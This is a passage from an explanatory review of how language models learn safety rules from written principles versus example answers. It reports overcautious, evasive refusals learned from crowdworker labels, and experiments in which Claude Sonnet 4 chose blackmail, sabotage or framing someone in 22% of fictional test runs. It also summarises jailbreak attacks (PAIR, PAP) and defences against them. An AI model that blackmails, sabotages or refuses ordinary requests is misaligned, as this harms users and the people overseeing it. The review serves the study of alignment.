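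None of the five methods reports the disagreement to the owner, although the robot could often settle it with one question, such as whether it may go on the rug as the owner does.

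## Written rules and example answers in the training of language models

The developer of a language model faces much the same choice as the robot's owner. Suppose the model must not help anyone break into a neighbour's wifi. The developer can write this rule and train the model on its text, or on reasoning about it. Or the developer can train the model on example answers, some helpful and some refusing, and leave it to infer the rule. People who use the finished model can also put a rule or a few worked examples in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers.

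Researchers have trained the same language model on different kinds of teaching material, which comes closer to a direct comparison than most of the robot studies do. But these experiments deal with harmful behaviour in general, and none compares teaching a single prohibition by its text alone with teaching it by examples alone.

### Learning from example answers

The simplest way to use examples is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests x, each with a good answer y, and adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce

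$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Here y_t is the t-th token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, and π_θ is the probability the model gives that token after the request and the earlier tokens. Training therefore makes the recorded answers more probable. If every recorded answer to a request about breaking into wifi is a refusal, the model will refuse more such requests, but the examples may not show whether it should help someone who has forgotten their own password.

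In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers, a second network called a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how this went wrong in earlier work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and one objectionable request could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. It had learned a rule that was too broad, and nobody could have found the mistake by reading tens of thousands of labels.

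### A boundary inside the model

Fine-tuning spreads what a model learns across its parameters, so there is no separate constraint to inspect. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) learn a separate constraint from examples. They treat writing as a constrained decision problem in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and harmful text has a cost.

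Chen and colleagues start from David Lindner's method, in which the permitted mixtures of expert behaviour form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A language model represents text with thousands of numbers, and computing the exact shape in that many dimensions is impractical, so they train a classifier to find the faces. This requires examples of unsafe text as well as safe text.

They run the language model on each example and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at one layer. A small added network turns these into a list of features f, most of them near zero. Each face k has a direction φ_k and a threshold ξ_k, and a text counts as safe if

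$$\phi_k\cdot f\le \xi_k\quad\text{for every face } k=1,\dots,K.$$

Apart from some terms that keep the numbers small, training minimises

$$\sum_{\text{safe}}\sum_{k}\big[\kappa+\phi_k\cdot f-\xi_k\big]_+\;+\;\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\big[\kappa-\phi_z\cdot f+\xi_z\big]_+ ,$$

where κ is a margin and [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero. The first sum pushes safe examples inside all the faces. The second pushes each unsafe example outside one face, z, which the algorithm assigns to it. One is enough because a text that breaks a single rule is already unsafe.

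The system then checks the activations before the model writes each token. If they are outside the polytope, it looks for the smallest change that would bring them back inside, and the model continues from the altered activations with its parameters unchanged.

The researchers tested this on three fairly small models. For each one, they trained the polytope on the three attack methods that worked best against that model, then tested it against nine methods.

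| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the polytope | With the polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, hardly changed. But under many of the attacks, the method could make Ministral's answers incoherent, which stops the attack without giving the user a proper refusal. An ordinary neural network of the same size classified examples as safe or unsafe more accurately, but worked less well for steering.

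The boundary also seems to have been too broad. When the researchers used it to reject requests outright, Ministral's exam score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, presumably because the system rejected harmless questions. When they used it for steering instead, the score stayed at about 63%, so the same errors had little effect.

Some faces came to resemble separate prohibitions, although the training labels were only "safe" or "unsafe". One reacted mainly to text about kidnapping and another to text about bullying. People still had to work out afterwards what each face covered, and many faces were rarely active.

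### Turning principles into examples

Bai and colleagues replaced the human labels about harm with sixteen written principles. They began by giving harmful requests to a model trained only to be helpful. In one example, the request was for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then added a principle to the prompt, asking the model to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and it wrote a critique. When they asked it to rewrite the answer, the new version advised against hacking. They ran the critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 requests, drawing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a fresh model on the revised answers together with ordinary helpful ones.

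In the second stage, this model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and another model chose between them according to a randomly drawn principle. These choices replaced the crowdworkers' judgements about harm in training the preference model, but people still judged helpfulness.

Even this method needed examples, because the model sometimes wrote a critique when it was supposed to write a revision. The researchers put worked examples of both in the prompt. They also found that using more principles did not make the revised answers score as less harmful, though they expected it to make the answers more varied.

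Crowdworkers judged the finished assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels about harm, and it was almost never evasive. This doesn't show that principles work better than examples, because the human labels were collected when crowdworkers rewarded evasion, but the workers who judged the finished assistants were told to prefer answers that explained their objections.

With too much training, the new assistant became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. If they had relied on human labels instead, they would probably have had to collect new ones to make the same correction.

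The principles were used only to produce training data, so the finished model never trained on their text. It still had to infer the rules from answers and scores.

### Training a model to reason about the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that this indirect approach wastes data and leaves models unsure where the limits are. OpenAI's alternative teaches the model the rules themselves:

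1. Train a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in the prompt and have the model reason about them before answering a request.
3. Discard poor results, using a second model that can read the rules.
4. Delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers that remain.
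5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using scores from a model that can read the rules.

Deleting the rules in the fourth step makes the model learn them. To reproduce reasoning that refers to a deleted rule, it must recall the rule from training. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher for a payment method the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

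OpenAI reports that o1, a model trained this way, was better than GPT-4o both at resisting attacks and at answering harmless requests. But o1 also reasons before it answers and GPT-4o does not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching the rules.

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, are mostly prohibitions. The Model Spec also includes a few example requests, usually with one answer that follows the rules and one that doesn't. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer provides the plan, while the other dwells on whether such a company is ethical. Examples like this help prevent the prohibitions from being read too broadly by showing a case they do not cover.

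OpenAI compares the pairing of written rules and example answers to a constitution and case law, much like Hart's statutes and precedents. It also warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. OpenAI says deliberative alignment helps with this problem but does not solve it.

### Adding reasons to the examples

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models. It gives reasons for its guidance, and Anthropic thinks that explaining them makes good values more likely to take hold in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic that are relevant to this idea.

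Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of fictional situation in which it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of runs. They then trained versions of the model on different examples.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
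| Resisting them and giving ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The second and third rows are close to a controlled comparison because in both, the model always behaves well in situations much like the tests. Some comparisons gave similar results when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. To produce the reasons, the researchers added prompt instructions, such as one to be deeply opposed to deception, and removed them before training, much as OpenAI removed its rules.

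The reasons mattered, perhaps because a deliberate omission is better evidence of a rule than an unintentional one, as von Wright pointed out. In the examples without reasons, the model often did its task and ignored the chance to misbehave, while in those with reasons it was more likely to consider the unethical option and reject it.

The advice examples were much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on them nevertheless worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about temptations like those in the tests. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated check for misconduct, where training on near copies of the tests had helped little.

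The advice depended heavily on the constitution's text. Claude drafted an answer, then rewrote it with the relevant section of the constitution in the prompt. Without this rewriting, misconduct was 19%. The advice therefore taught a written standard through examples, so the result doesn't show what either the text or the examples would achieve alone.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on the constitution more directly, using documents that discussed it and fictional stories about AI systems behaving well. In one test, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They also compared training on documents with training on the same information rewritten as chat questions and answers. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and invented less, but the two groups differed less on open-ended questions about values. The training did not fully instill the constitution,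 since the model's answers changed depending on whether it was asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think.

Training on stories about good behaviour does not always help. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. The first trained on 340 million tokens of documents in which AI systems behaved well, the second trained on documents in which they behaved badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

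On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In tests where the model worked as an agent, they did not differ significantly on average. In chat, the copy trained on good behaviour and the copy trained on bad behaviour did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. OpenAI suggests that any documents about the subject may make it more prominent to the model, however the AI systems in them behave.

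The two companies' results are compatible, since OpenAI used someone else's stories and left out the safety training that normally follows. OpenAI did not test training on the text of a specification, so its result provides little evidence about written rules.

Rewarding good behaviour can also have broad effects. In another 2026 experiment, OpenAI added a small share of data that rewarded beneficial traits to standard reinforcement learning. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports improvements on 44 of 53 evaluations. So the plain examples used by Kutasov and colleagues may have done poorly because they were narrow, as well as because they lacked reasons.

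Reasons have also helped in a task unrelated to prohibitions. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) compares language models that learned to rate the quality of answers using written explanations with models that learned without them. When models learned from one set of chatbot conversations to rate how natural answers sounded, explanations reduced their errors on four of six other datasets and increased them slightly on two.

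### Rules and cases with the same requests

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing rules with examples. The researchers prepared three sets of answers to 500 harmful requests. Each answer in the first set was just a stock refusal. In the second, a model reasoned about a long list of detailed rules before answering. In the third, it had a short general rule, such as to consider social norms and the law, along with some example cases. They fine-tuned two small open models on each set and attacked them in two ways. In PAIR, another model keeps rewriting the harmful request until it works, while PAP misrepresents the request to make it more persuasive. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

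| Training answers | LLaMA-3-8B, PAIR | LLaMA-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 44 | 19 | 84 | 49 |
| Stock refusals | 37 | 9 | 51 | 6 |
| Long rules | 38 | 15 | 80 | 40 |
| Short rule and cases | 30 | 12 | 79 | 31 |

The short rule with cases did better than the long rules in every column, though sometimes only slightly. Stock refusals were the best defence in three of the four columns, but they made the models refuse many more harmless requests. The training set contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have fitted the stock refusals perfectly. Constraint inference has the same problem when a learner forbids everything the expert didn't do. Reasoning might help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. After training with the short rule and cases, the models still answered 85% and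 87% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, down from 88% and 89%.

Jin and colleagues conclude that cases are preferable to long lists of rules. But the two versions they compared both included a written rule, and they differed in the rule's length as well as in whether they included cases. A short rule without cases might have done just as well.

The researchers then replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The model lost a point for complying with a harmful request, earned nothing for a bare refusal, and gained a point for a refusal with any reasoning. Another term limited how far it drifted from the original model. For LLaMA-3-8B, the success rate of attacks fell to 20% with PAIR and 8% with PAP, and the model answered 89% of the harmless requests, slightly more than before training. Some of this improvement may come from the limit on drift, since it keeps the model close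 to one that already answered most harmless requests.

### Rules and cases in the prompt

A rule in a prompt affects only the conversation in which it appears. It does not change the model's parameters, but every token the model writes depends partly on it. Worked examples in a prompt work the same way. If a prompt contains three requests with suitable answers, the model tends to continue the pattern. A rule is quicker to write than examples, but the model may misread it, particularly if it contains a negation.

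Jin and colleagues also tried their rules and cases in prompts, without any fine-tuning. They again measured the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model and attack | Neither | Long rules | Short rule and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, PAIR | 44 | 78 | 72 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, PAP | 19 | 62 | 56 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, PAIR | 34 | 59 | 55 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, PAP | 39 | 51 | 39 |
| Deepthought-8B, PAIR | 84 | 56 | 48 |
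| Deepthought-8B, PAP | 49 | 27 | 20 |

A short rule with cases did better than long rules for every model and attack. But in most of the LLaMA tests, both prompts made the model easier to attack. Jin and colleagues blame the long rules for drawing attention to the listed dangers and away from others. That can't be the whole explanation, because the short rule with cases made the models nearly as easy to attack. Both prompts also told the model to reason about safety first, and the LLaMA models had no special training in reasoning. Both prompts helped Deepthought-8B, which did have such training.

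The long rules also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests. The researchers suspect that words like "eliminate" triggered refusals, as in one user's question about how to eliminate jobs at a company. All three models are weak by present standards, so newer ones may handle long rules better.

### From examples back to text

If a company has thousands of example judgements and no written rule, it can use a language model to write one. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for data in which people chose the better of two answers. A model proposes principles that would explain some of the choices. The system then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests these on the data and retains the best. Using the final list, another model that has not seen the original choices should be able to reproduce most of them.

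Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested this on three datasets with six combinations of models. A model given the list of principles agreed with people's choices 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When a model instead applied each principle separately and the researchers took a majority vote, the result agreed with people's choices 60.7% of the time. The two methods agreed with each other only 73% of the time, although both used the same principles. If one answer is more accurate and the other is shorter, a list that favours accuracy and brevity doesn't determine which to choose.

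Different models also interpret the wording differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time, compared with 80.5% agreement within a single model. Rewriting weak principles using cases where they had failed raised agreement between the two ways of applying the list to 78%, but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

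Very different lists of principles could predict people's choices equally well, just as the rug and the lamp explained the expert's detour equally well. The choices also don't show whether a principle inferred from them was a prohibition or only a preference, because someone who prefers the shorter of two answers has not forbidden the longer one.

A model may also follow a rule without being able to state it. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), researchers trained versions of GPT-3 to state classification rules and tested each version on a kind of rule left out of that training. The models failed every time on seven of the ten kinds, including "does not contain the word W". GPT-3 is now very old, so this is weak evidence about current models.

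In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) propose a system that would learn a task's reward and safety constraints from good and bad demonstrations, and express the constraints in ordinary language. It would then train an agent to earn reward within those constraints, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes to keep the agent safe in unfamiliar conditions. The uses they suggest include preventing toxic or false statements.

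The researchers tested a much simpler version, in which an agent crossed a grid of 25 squares to reach a goal. The agent received its position as a sentence, such as "You are in room (2, 3)", but it learned the constraint as a table of the probability that each move would enter a forbidden square. The researchers supplied the reward. Partway through training, they added a second forbidden square and new demonstrations that took it into account.

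| Agent | Reached the goal safely, before and after | Violations per run, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 16%, 19% | 1.76, 2.59 |
| Learned constraint | 21%, 23% | 0.83, 1.52 |
| Constraint written by hand | 21%, 21% | 1.10, 1.86 |

The learned constraint roughly halved violations before the change and reduced them by about 40% afterwards. But even the agent with the handwritten constraint usually failed, so the training method was probably too weak to test the constraints well. The results also varied a lot between repetitions.

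Chua and colleagues then used DistilBERT, a small language model, as the agent. With the learned constraint, it never entered a forbidden square but reached the goal in only 20% of runs. With the handwritten constraint, it reached the goal in 90% of runs and averaged fewer than 0.1 violations per run. The absence of violations with the learned constraint does not show that the agent learned the right prohibition, because it rarely reached the goal.

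The experiment shows that a system can learn from labelled demonstrations which squares are forbidden, and revise what it has learned when it gets new demonstrations. Chua and colleagues did not test whether the system could learn the reward at the same time, handle conversations or resist hostile prompts. The system also never produced a constraint as a readable sentence.
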